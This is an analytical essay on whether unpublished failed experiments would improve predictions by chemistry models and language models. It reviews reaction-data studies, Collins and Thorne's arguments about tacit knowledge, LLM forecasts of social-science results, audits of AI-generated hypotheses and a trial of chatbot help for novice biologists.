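If hearing about failures helps scientists choose better experiments, records of failures should improve a model's predictions. Chemists can test this because their laboratory notebooks often list failed reactions as well as successful ones. Most of the tests used small statistical models trained on tables of reactions, not language models, but they come closest to measuring how much is lost when failures are left out.

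### Why successes alone are not enough

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as reactions that work and reactions that don't. If every reaction in its training data worked, it can get every example right by always predicting "works", without learning to distinguish reactions that work from those that fail.

Suppose chemists have published 42 successful runs of a reaction, 40 of them at 90 °C and two at 150 °C. The table shows two possible sets of unpublished failures, each consistent with those results.

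| | Published successes | Unpublished failures if heat does no harm | Unpublished failures if heat ruins the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 150 °C | 2 | 0 | 28 |

Two reported successes at 150 °C could come from only two attempts, if heat does no harm, or from 30, if heat usually ruins the reaction. A model trained only on successes can't tell these cases apart. It may still favour 90 °C, but only because more chemists reported it, so it treats popularity as evidence of success.

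A human who has only read the same papers has the same problem, unlike a chemist who has spent a month on failed runs at 150 °C.

### Failed syntheses from old notebooks

In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College in Pennsylvania tried to give a model that chemist's experience. They worked on crystals that form when chemists heat vanadium, selenium and an organic molecule in water. According to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016), they used data from nearly 4,000 experiments. Some were published successes, but the researchers had to transcribe the failures from unpublished notes. They also added chemical properties of the ingredients, which gave the model a basis for predictions about new molecules.

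For the test, they chose 34 organic molecules that nobody had tried in these reactions. ChemistryViews reports that 89% of the reactions the model recommended succeeded, compared with 78% for experienced chemists, so the model's choices failed about half as often. The new molecules resembled those in the training data, but the success rate did not depend on the degree of similarity.

Bisht and colleagues cite this result as evidence that AI systems perform worse because they lack failure data. It is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares a model with chemists, and a model might beat chemists simply by weighing thousands of records consistently. Finding out what the failures contributed requires comparing models trained with and without them. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, a conference abstract on the same crystals, describes such a comparison and reports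 that excluding the failures made models overconfident.

The result also casts some doubt on the idea that people have an advantage. If the chemists came from the group whose notebooks supplied the data, they had a better chance than anyone to learn from those failures in person, but the model's choices were still better than theirs.

### Random experiments against human habit

Several of the same researchers then asked whether chemists' notebooks are a good sample of what is possible. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) looked at which amines chemists use. Amines are the organic molecules around which these crystals form. In a database of 5,010 published structures of this type, 70 of the 415 amines (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures.

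To test whether the popular amines were popular because they work better, the researchers picked 27 of them and 28 that were rare or absent from the database, all easy to buy, with no significant difference in price. They generated ten recipes for each amine, choosing the acidity and amount of amine at random within sensible limits, and carried out 548 reactions. The students who ran the reactions and scored the crystals did not know which amines were popular.

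At least one recipe produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the other 28 (75%). A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, so the popular amines were no better than the others. Jia and colleagues conclude that chemists choose amines largely out of habit. However, they measured popularity across a broad family of metal oxides and ran their reactions in only one branch of it, the vanadium borates. Some amines may be popular because they work well with other metals.

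The choice of conditions was even narrower. Three students had recorded 557 vanadium borate reactions in their notebooks over three years, nearly all at pH 8, the value in the first published report. The random experiments showed that reactions could succeed over a wide pH range.

Jia and colleagues then trained one set of models on the human-chosen reactions and another on the random ones, using the same 37 amines for both. They tested the best model from each set on 110 further random reactions with 11 new amines.

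| | Trained on 467 human-chosen reactions | Trained on 370 random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Share of the successful reactions it identified | 46% | 85% |
| Amines for which it found a successful reaction, out of the 7 that had one | 5 | 7 |

Only 41 of the 110 test reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on three years of human choices did only six percentage points better. It disagreed with the other model about 23 reactions, predicting failure for all of them, and was wrong about 16.

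Both training sets in this experiment contained failures, but one covered a wider range of conditions than the other. Range matters because a hundred failures recorded at pH 8 don't show what happens at pH 5. People often cite the experiment in support of recording failures, but it didn't compare training with and without them.

The test also favoured the random training set, because the test reactions were random too. A test on reactions that chemists would choose might have given a different result. In a follow-up that hints at this, the laboratory ran reactions that only one of the models predicted would succeed. For the two amines where each model made such predictions, the model trained on human choices was right 16 times out of 20 and the other model 12 times. For six more amines, only the model trained on random reactions made such predictions, and at least one was correct for each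 amine.

Joshua Schrier, one of the researchers, told Chemistry World that including failures is "essential" for predictive models. The temperature example supports his claim, but his own experiment suggests that including failures isn't enough.

### Ten thousand published reactions

These experiments are now old and cover a small area of chemistry. A larger test used the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a very popular reaction that joins two organic fragments. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) collected more than 10,000 published examples and trained models to predict the best conditions. Even when choosing only a solvent and a base, the models could not make meaningful predictions. This was true of every type tested, from simple neural networks to the most advanced models of the time. According to a later paper on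 reaction yields, they did no better than a model based only on how popular each set of conditions was.

We would expect this from the temperature example, but it does not prove that missing failures were the cause. Beker and colleagues could not add the failures back to see whether predictions improved. Habit could have the same effect. If nearly everyone uses the same few solvents, even a complete record of failures would contain little about other solvents. Several of the same chemists soon turned to a different method, in which results from new experiments guide the choice of the next ones. Angello, Rathore and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling*.

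Models trained on published data have also done badly at predicting yield, the share of the possible product that a reaction produces. Researchers usually score these predictions with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. *On the use of real-world datasets for reaction yield prediction* (Saebi, Nan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that scored 0.81 on Suzuki reactions from an automated screen but at most 0.388 on those from US patents. The model's developers blamed the patents' bias towards high yields for an even lower score on larger-scale reactions.

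That bias seems to be common. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* finds that yields for another widely used reaction are skewed upwards in both patents and papers. It suggests that chemists may have kept adjusting low-yielding reactions until they improved, in which case the record contains the final results but leaves out the earlier attempts.

### A drug company's notebooks

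Chemists had long assumed that companies' internal notebooks would solve the problem if it was only one of missing failures, but outsiders couldn't check because companies kept the data private. Saebi and colleagues obtained records of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions from the electronic notebooks of the drug company AstraZeneca and made them public. After cleaning the data, they had 781 reactions, of which 39.9% had yielded no product.

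They trained a range of models on these records and, for comparison, on two sets of automated screening experiments. The best models scored 0.83 and 0.95 on the screening data but only 0.27 on the notebooks, even though failures made up two fifths of the notebook record. Several models did no better on the notebooks than a baseline that randomly shuffled the data.

One reason is that the notebooks cover only a tiny fraction of the possible reactions. They involve 340 compounds of one type, 260 of another, 24 ligands (molecules that tune the catalyst), 15 bases and 15 solvents, which allow more than 470 million combinations. The 781 reactions in the notebooks are fewer than two in every million of these. By contrast, the screening experiments on the same reaction tried nearly every combination of a few ingredients and made only five different products. Most of the screening reactions held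 back for testing closely resemble reactions in the training data, so a score of 0.95 is weak evidence of how well a model would do on unfamiliar chemistry.

Inconsistent results may also help explain the drop to 0.27. Only 35 entries repeated an earlier reaction exactly, and the same recipe sometimes gave very different yields. But when Saebi and colleagues added random errors of up to 15% to the recorded yields, the altered figures still matched the originals with an R² of 0.91, so ordinary variation from run to run explains little of the drop. Larger errors could explain more, and some are probably among the yields recorded as zero in the notebooks.

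AstraZeneca's notebooks do support good predictions of which chemicals to add to a given pair of ingredients. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, trained models to suggest these chemicals, and the recorded answer was among the top three suggestions about 90% of the time. They also found that the models need regular retraining because chemists' preferences change. This suggests the models had partly learned the habits of AstraZeneca's chemists, which are easier to learn from a notebook than what would happen with other chemicals.

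Franklin, Donaldson and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting Mechanistic Information from an Open Data Set* that chemists are increasingly depositing the results of automated screens in public databases, particularly for the most popular reactions. This may improve the available data, because screens record poor yields as routinely as good ones. Each deposit therefore adds failures to the written record, though these will mostly be failures of popular reactions.

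### What "failed" can mean

In the AstraZeneca notebooks, a yield of zero could mean that the reaction did not work, that someone made a mistake, or that someone did a trial run and never measured the yield. The chemists had often noted the reason in a comments field, so Saebi and colleagues could sort and correct some of these entries.

Sometimes nobody knows why an experiment failed. Chemistry World's *All Suzuki–Miyaura articles* lists a report that solid sodium alkoxides, a common type of base, react with carbon dioxide, which can hamper a coupling reaction but sometimes improves one. A chemist who didn't know this could record a failure, blame the idea being tested, and leave no clue that the base had caused it.

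Errors like this matter most when they affect some kinds of experiment more than others. Suppose method A works 80% of the time with fresh reagents, but its reagents spoil easily and ruin 30% of its runs. Method B works 60% of the time with fresh reagents, and spoiled ones ruin only 5% of its runs. The notebook will show success rates of 56% for A and 57% for B. A model trained on it will rate the two methods about equal. That is correct for a laboratory that keeps using stale reagents, but with fresh reagents A is much better.

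A weak test can also miss a real effect, so the record has to include how sensitive the test was and whether its controls worked.

People in the laboratory can do better than a model that has only the notebook, because they can check the bottle or repeat the run. But the recordings of laboratory meetings showed that scientists often change their first explanation of a surprising result after following it up, so a notebook entry from the day of the experiment may contain only the explanation they later dropped.

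### Four experiments nobody ran

Even a notebook that recorded every failure with the correct reason would still have the selective labels problem, because it would have no results for experiments that nobody ran. If a chemist thought of five ways to make a new crystal but had time to try only one, the notebook would have no results for the other four.

| Experiment | Chemist's estimate of success | True chance of success | Result in the notebook? |
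|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | Yes |
| B | 45% | 40% | No |
| C | 40% | 45% | No |
| D | 30% | 10% | No |
| E | 20% | 70% | No |

The chemist runs A. After many similar choices, the chemist will see from the notebook that experiments like A work about half the time, and will lower the estimate for A from 60% to 50%. That is still higher than the 45% for B, so the chemist will keep choosing A and never find out that E is the best option. The chemist also can't tell from the notebook that rejecting D was wise but rejecting E was a mistake.

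A student who attended every meeting might hear the chemist's reasons for rejecting E, which a list of results leaves out. But those reasons are no more reliable than the estimate they produced. Selective labels therefore don't give people an advantage over machines, because there is no result for E that either could learn from.

A model trained on notebooks from many laboratories might do better, since another group may have run E. This works only if groups make different choices, and chemists' concentration on 70 amines suggests that they often make the same ones.

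The only sure way to get the missing results is to run some of the rejected experiments. Air Street Press suggests that funders set aside a small part of a grant for the runner-up experiment, provided that the laboratory deposits the result and a record of how it decided. In this example the runner-up is B, which would not lead the chemist to E. A random choice among the four rejected experiments would pick E a quarter of the time, but it would waste just as many runs on D. Jia and colleagues reduced such waste by ruling out impossible recipes before choosing at random.

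### What recent work on AI scientists adds

In 2025 and 2026 the argument moved from small chemistry models to AI systems that read the literature and propose research. The best recent evidence that outcome data improve predictions comes from an experiment in which Wang, Liu and colleagues gave machine-learning records to language models, but it tested the effect of outcomes in general, not failures in particular.

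Bisht and colleagues cite Ding and Li (2025), who tested language models on simulated discovery tasks. The models could extend known results step by step, but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues attribute this to training data that omits failed tests. They may be right, but training models to be agreeable, or a lack of general ability, could also cause this mistake. To test their explanation, we would need to train a model on failed tests and see whether it gives up bad hypotheses sooner.

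*Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan's 2026 position paper, makes the broadest claim, that AI systems will amplify the literature's bias. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published claims presented as successes minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that 92% look successful and takes 36% as the share that replicate, a gap of 56 percentage points.

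Chauhan then multiplies three figures for the bias an AI system might add when it searches the literature (1.4), writes up what it finds (1.3) and judges the result (1.2). The product is about 2.18. Chauhan chose the figures with related findings in mind, rather than measuring them in a working system, and calls them first-order estimates. Chauhan notes that smaller multipliers would still produce amplification, but the paper's definition requires each one to be at least 1, so no stage can reduce the bias. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, although a difference between two shares can't be more than 1. Chauhan describes this as saturation, but it is unclear what the number means.

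The gap measures published claims that don't hold up, not failures that went unpublished. If chemists published only reactions that worked, the gap would be zero even if every failure stayed in a notebook. The models that Beker and colleagues tested could have had the same trouble even if the literature contained no false claims.

The paper describes four ways an AI system might go wrong.

| Failure mode | What would happen | Evidence in the paper |
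|---|---|---|
| Confident rediscovery | A system proposes an idea that experiments have already discredited | A worked example |
| Ghost evidence accumulation | Several systems use the same biased literature and cite each other, so they seem to agree independently | Invented citations in conference papers |
| Replication laundering | A claim from one system comes back as another system's confirmation of it | An argument from how such systems work |
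| Confidence miscalibration | A system is confident about claims that have little or no support from replications | Tests in which chatbots overlooked retractions |

The worked example is ego depletion, the theory that people use up their self-control. A system that found only the early, positive papers might propose new treatments based on it. But a large replication published in 2016 found little support for the theory. Because that result was published, any system could find it, and missing it would be a search failure that better software could fix.

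The retraction tests are the paper's firmest evidence. Chauhan cites Thelwall and colleagues (2025), who had a small OpenAI model write 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers. None of the reports mentioned the problems. That is a serious fault, but the model was much weaker than today's models, and again the missing information was public. Chauhan acknowledges that the list of failure modes is "conceptual rather than validated" and calls for experiments that vary how many null results a system can see.

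Yinan Wang's *AI Scientists Are Only as Good as Their Evidence* (2026) varied the information available to an AI agent that decides whether a drug project is worth pursuing. Wang works for Noah AI, which owns the database being tested, so the experiment has a conflict of interest. One version of the agent could only search the web. A second also had public databases and instructions for valuing drugs. A third had all of that plus Noah AI's private records of drug programmes, trials and deals. All three used the same language model on 13 drug projects.

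| | Web search only | Plus public tools and instructions | Plus Noah AI's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of listed competitors found | 25% | 38% | 96% |
| Recommendations within the accepted range | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Quality of the decision, out of 10 | 7.01 | 6.96 | 7.65 |

The large difference in competitors found is nearly circular, because Wang drew up the list of competitors from the same family of private data and then had experts revise it. The paper's headline score has the same flaw, because it multiplies decision quality, as rated by a panel of language models, by the share of competitors found. Wang acknowledges the circularity and says the answer key is no substitute for knowing how the drugs eventually fared.

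The experiment tests private commercial information in general, and failures are only part of that. The database made no difference to whether the agent made an acceptable recommendation, which is the measure closest to research taste. With only 13 projects, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But if unpublished records were decisive for choices like these, a test designed by the company that sells them would probably have shown an effect.

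## What text-trained models know of unwritten science

Most of the chemistry models in those experiments learned only from tables of reactions. A language model was also trained on much writing in which scientists explain, argue and complain. It may have learned some of their judgement, including judgement formed by watching experiments fail. Collins, whose laser study did much to show that papers leave things out, has given one of the better reasons to think this is possible, though he has also argued at length that it doesn't apply to machines.

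### Learning to talk like a physicist

In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), Collins described interactional expertise as the ability to talk expertly about a practical skill without being able to practise it. It lies between knowing facts and having a skill, and people acquire it by talking at length with practitioners. Sociologists of science and many scientists have it.

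Collins tested the idea on himself in a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. He had spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, but had never done their work. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and judges who knew the field could not reliably tell which answers came from the physicist.

This was only one man answering a short list of questions, but it suggests that someone can learn a good deal of a field's judgement from its language, without doing lab work. Collins also argued that although a community's language depends on the bodies its members have, one person can learn it without having the same kind of body. A colour-blind person who lives among people who see colours can learn to talk about colours as they do. On this account, lacking hands should not stop a machine from learning which experiments physicists think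 are worth doing.

### Why Collins denies it to language models

Collins thinks a learner has to pick up a community's language by taking part in its conversations, and that reading its texts is no substitute. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) apply this to current AI systems. They say a new scientific idea begins in conversation within a small group of experts who trust one another. (They count emails and text messages as conversation once people have met.) The group argues about the idea and drops or refines it, and little about it reaches print before then. A language model learns from the printed record and takes no part in these conversations, so it is exposed to ideas after most of the arguing is over.

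Their main example concerns what to ignore, which is a large part of research taste. For a 2014 study, Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent said it was professionally done. All the same, the physicists recognised it as fringe science and did not follow it up. Combining their answers with his own knowledge of the field, Collins listed eight reasons:

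1. Training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. The style was subtly wrong.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or anything like it by him.
6. He had little record of scientific accomplishment.
7. The journal and the paper mostly cited the same small circle of people.
8. It was a typical anti-relativity paper, and physics had finished with those.

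Collins and Thorne describe these criteria as almost entirely tacit, which seems wrong for most of the list. The last six concern the standing of a journal, an author or a line of argument, which anyone with a citation database and a good knowledge of the literature could estimate. Collins and Thorne partly concede this when they say that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria through the statistics of written text.

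Collins and Thorne reply that physicists would not accept such statistics as a substitute for understanding, because a purely statistical filter would reject every radical idea. Physicists do consider some wild ideas, especially from people they respect, as they did when Joseph Weber claimed that his detectors were orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed. But a physicist who dismisses a paper because "I have never heard of the author" would also reject an unknown genius. One of the physicists volunteered that he might be missing an unknown Einstein. Collins and Thorne don't report testing a language model on the fringe paper, which would have been easy to do.

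The case also complicates the idea of interactional expertise. Collins and Thorne say that Collins, though fluent, lacks the apprenticeship in physics as a whole that he would need to make the physicists' judgements. If they are right, the judges in the imitation game were testing something narrower than taste, because a person can answer questions about a field as a physicist would without being the right person to decide what the field should do next.

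Their point about timing is harder to dismiss. Much of what scientists first know only through conversation is later published, as the importance of short leads in the TEA laser was, but by then the scientists are discussing something else. A model trained on text would always lag behind the group at the frontier, however much text it was trained on, as would every scientist outside that group.

Collins and Thorne make an exception for a kind of research they call hypernormal science, in which everyone agrees so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving many set puzzles. They think machines could contribute to such research, and they give molecular biology as an example. The example is surprising, because Edward's nine colleagues had nine ways of preparing a plasmid. Perhaps molecular biologists agree more about what to study than about how to do it. A model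 needs only the first kind of agreement to choose research.

### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne use the Monty Hall puzzle to show that models depend on what people have already written. One of three closed boxes holds a car, and the other two each hold a goat. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to box B. The contestant should accept, because A has a one in three chance of holding the car and B now has two in three.

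In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still advised switching, although the contestant could see what was behind each door. About a year later, ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think it more likely that people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand, than that models had become better at reasoning.

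To decide between these explanations, they needed a puzzle that nobody had discussed. In April 2025 they asked 20 models about survivors of an apocalypse who play the game with a car and two goats. All 20 gave switching to B as the answer. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk, to a car with no petrol. Someone who wants a goat should stay with A, which has a two in three chance of holding one.

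Collins and Thorne asked people the same question, got 14 replies and discarded four. The other ten all raised the possibility that the goat had become the better prize, although several were unsure about the odds.

The contrast is large, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the human respondents, which may have alerted them that the apocalypse was included for a reason. Of the four discarded replies, one was a bare "yes", the same advice every model gave, one was a bare "no", and two disputed the original solution. The models in the panel are also well behind today's.

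They expect later models to get the puzzle right within a year or two, because people will have read and discussed their paper. This makes the theory hard to test, because they can attribute a new model's failure to a lack of human understanding and its success to having learned the answer from humans. A fairer test would need new puzzles that nobody publishes until the models have answered them.

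In one other variation, Collins kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, so that a contestant could see where they had gone. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, which counts against the theory, since presumably nobody had written about it before. Collins and Thorne admit that how ChatGPT did it "remains a puzzle".

Their last group of examples shows the opposite danger, too much text on one subject. Someone told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that a dead cat had been put in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked for the probability that the cat would be alive. The model answered 50%, the textbook answer to Schrödinger's thought experiment. A model judging research may make a similar mistake, predicting the usual result for a proposed experiment that resembles a thousand published ones but differs in one crucial detail.

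### Rules that nobody stated

The opposing view is that a model can learn something of scientists' unstated judgement if that judgement affects what they write. In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts itself to reduce its errors. It can therefore learn whatever helps it predict, such as the rules of grammar, whether or not anyone has put it into words. Chemists who distrust a reagent may never say so, but they will use it less often, hedge when they report on it and add an extra control.

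The two sides disagree about how much of what scientists say in private a model can reconstruct from other text. Collins expects models to fail wherever nobody has yet written the answer down, while his opponents expect them to succeed if they were trained on enough similar cases. So the useful tests are those where the answer exists but was not in the training text.

### Experiments that were not in the training data

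Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind using 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment, groups of people read different messages and then answer the same questions. The team gave GPT-4 a message, the questions and the profile of an imaginary respondent, including age, education, ethnicity and party, and asked how that person would answer. They simulated many respondents and compared the average answers for each message, as the original researchers had done with real people.

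The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and 0.90 for the studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended.

That second figure matters because unwritten outcomes give people an advantage only if models can't infer them. A model that predicts a published result may be repeating the answer from the paper or an article about it. It can't do that with an unpublished result, so it must have inferred the result from indirect traces, in this case from everything people have written about what persuades or annoys them.

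*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in July 2026, has slightly different totals (469 effects and 119,330 participants) and confirms that the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public. Some openly available models also did well. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants.

The team also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large projects that each compare many ways of changing people's attitudes or behaviour. Its predictions were less accurate here, but again comparable with pooled forecasts, this time from experts. Experts in a field like this should know about interventions that colleagues tried and dropped without publishing. Their forecasts still did not beat those of a model trained on text, which suggests that this knowledge was not decisive.

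But the human forecasters may have had information that GPT-4 lacked. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* paper, notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone. That could mean each had information the other lacked. However, averaging two sets of forecasts also cancels some of their errors, so it can help even when both draw on the same information.

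GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters made the same mistake, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on the research in the German newspaper taz. The correlation between predicted and real effects doesn't reveal this error, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. But the number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on the predictions would recruit only a quarter of the people required. A study designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the predicted effect would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the real one, and most such studies would produce misleading null results.

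"Unpublished" here means that a study was not public when the training data ended. Many of these studies may simply have been recent, and they were not a sample of the studies that researchers never publish. All were finished experiments with a preregistered plan, so the test includes no technical failures or abandoned approaches. The subject matter also suits a language model unusually well, because people write far more about their opinions and what changed them than about how a crystal behaves at 150 °C.

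### What later tests add

Later researchers have mostly studied whether training improves this ability and how far it extends. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments with open data. On studies entirely new to the models, the best model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 36% better. The models were trained on participants' answers rather than published conclusions, so this is another case where outcome data improved prediction. This approach may also offer a remedy for missing papers, since a study's data can be useful for training a model even if nobody writes the study up.

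Other tests covered messier experiments but relied on published ones. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) moved from surveys to experiments in everyday settings. A later article, *The AI interviewer*, summarises this work and reports an accuracy of about 78% over 276 economics experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion*, which also summarises it, reports that accuracy was very uneven, and lower for studies on gender or outside the West. Since the experiments came from the literature, a model could have read about some of them, and the selection of positive results for publication could have made the outcomes easier to guess.

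*The AI interviewer* also reports on 154 psychology experiments that another team repeated with GPT-4 in place of human subjects. The simulation recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one variable's effect depends on another. This is worrying for research taste, because many good research ideas are about when a known effect will disappear.

By 2024, models had beaten experts at predicting results in neuroscience. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* gives scores of 81% for general models, 86% for one trained further on neuroscience and 63% for the experts. The margin is wide for a laboratory science, where one would expect unwritten knowledge to help the experts. But the scores cover only studies that neuroscientists chose to publish. Predicting which result would appear in a journal is a slightly different skill from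 predicting what would happen in the laboratory, and reading journals teaches the first particularly well.

Models still miss things that people know from living through recent events. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at a low reasoning setting to simulate respondents to three American surveys. Over nearly 300 questions, the simulated results were wrong by an average of 12 percentage points. The model estimated that 3% of Americans had heard a lot about data centres, when the survey found 25%, and that 46% approved of President Trump, when the survey found 34%.

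These errors don't contradict the result with survey experiments, because Pew measured levels of opinion and Hewitt's team measured differences between groups. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 40% to 45%, and a model predicts a rise from 52% to 57%. The model overestimates support by 12 points in both groups but correctly predicts the 5-point effect. A model can therefore be badly out of date about current conditions and still be good at predicting what a change will do. Someone choosing between two experiments mostly needs that ability, though a model that doesn't know a rival group has just solved the problem would be wrong about current conditions.

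### Why models seldom predict that nothing will happen

The largest study of AI-generated research ideas supports a more pessimistic view. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues gathered 121,640 recent preprints, 68% of them in biology, with smaller numbers in medicine, social science and chemistry. A language model extracted each preprint's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. The team then gave 26 models only the puzzle and background and asked for new hypotheses. They sent each author five of these, chosen to differ from one another, and asked how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and whether the author would want to pursue it.

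In total, 6,749 scientists replied, about one for every 18 preprints, and gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They resembled non-respondents on every characteristic the team could observe.

In an analysis that did not depend on the ratings, the team trained a classifier to spot null hypotheses, which claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Human authors proposed these only occasionally, and every model, including two research agents that could search the web, proposed them even less often.

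Bao and colleagues blame the training data, which contain few null results because scientists seldom publish them. They also claim that the deeper knowledge of what doesn't work exists only in failed experiments, rejected grant applications, abandoned notebooks and the "tacit kill lists circulated in laboratories", none of which gets into training. In their view, more reasoning can't recover this knowledge because nobody recorded it.

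The audit doesn't establish this, though all of it may be true. The audit measured what models propose when someone asks for hypotheses, and a model could have learned that an idea would fail and still not offer "this will have no effect" as its suggestion. Most people who ask for ideas want something that might work, and developers train models to give people what they want. To find out whether models lack the knowledge, we would have to ask them which effects are absent and check their answers.

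The human authors also already knew their results, because their hypotheses came from finished preprints, whereas the models saw only the puzzle. As Medawar complained, a paper tends to tidy up the thinking behind it, and someone whose experiment found no effect can write an introduction that treats this as a serious possibility from the outset. Some of the authors' greater readiness to propose null hypotheses may therefore be hindsight.

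In the same study, Bao and colleagues also examined whether AI is making the record worse. They ran their classifier over nearly 39 million abstracts in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 and found no null claims in about three quarters of them. That share had been falling for years, possibly because of preregistration and the replication crisis, but it rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, where researchers use AI more.

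The timing is suggestive, but much else changed in science after 2022. A chatbot that polishes an abstract may also cut a null finding that remains in the body of the paper. If the trend is real, though, future models will learn from a literature that mentions failure less often than the one today's models learned from.

### Learning taste from verdicts

The same study contains some of the best evidence for the opposing view. Bao and colleagues first asked existing AI systems to rate the hypotheses as the scientists had. The systems' ratings correlated poorly with the scientists', never above 0.35 on any measure. The team then trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on the scientists' ratings.

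The model learned from pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. It gives each hypothesis a score. If the scores are a and b, the predicted chance that the scientist rated the first one higher is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when the first is one point higher. Training adjusts the scores to fit the scientists' choices, with a larger gap where a scientist's ratings were further apart. The model never receives the scientists' reasons for preferring one hypothesis to another.

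The table shows how often each system picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher, on pairs kept out of training.

| | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing model of human preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI research agent (o4-mini) | 43% | 41% | 55% |

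For comparison, the team calculated that two peer reviewers of conference papers agree 61% of the time on which of two submissions is better. The reviewers were doing a different task, so this figure is only a rough guide to how well anyone could do. Even so, Bao and colleagues seem justified in concluding that the finer points of scientific taste are "not ineffable".

This matters for unpublished failures because the raters had written the papers themselves, and so were among the people most likely to know what had already failed in similar work. A biologist who once wasted a summer on an approach will give a similar idea a low probability, and a model trained on that rating can learn something from the failure even though nobody wrote it up. Experts' ratings may therefore contain traces of the kill lists, and they are much easier to collect than notebooks.

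Scientists in the study preferred ideas that resembled their own, so a model trained to imitate their verdicts will learn the same prejudice. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the scores have the same limit as those on the *TASTE* test of AI safety proposals. Some fine-tuned systems now predict the measured results of AI papers, which is stronger evidence of taste.

### Novices with a chatbot

Those tests all concern judgement. The main evidence on whether AI systems can help someone carry out an experiment is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial examined whether systems that score well on written biology tests can help a beginner acquire laboratory skills, including ones that could be misused.

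The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked independently in a real laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions, without instructors or written protocols. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks in cell and molecular biology.

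| | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

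Because of this, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they designed after the trial. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Participants with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

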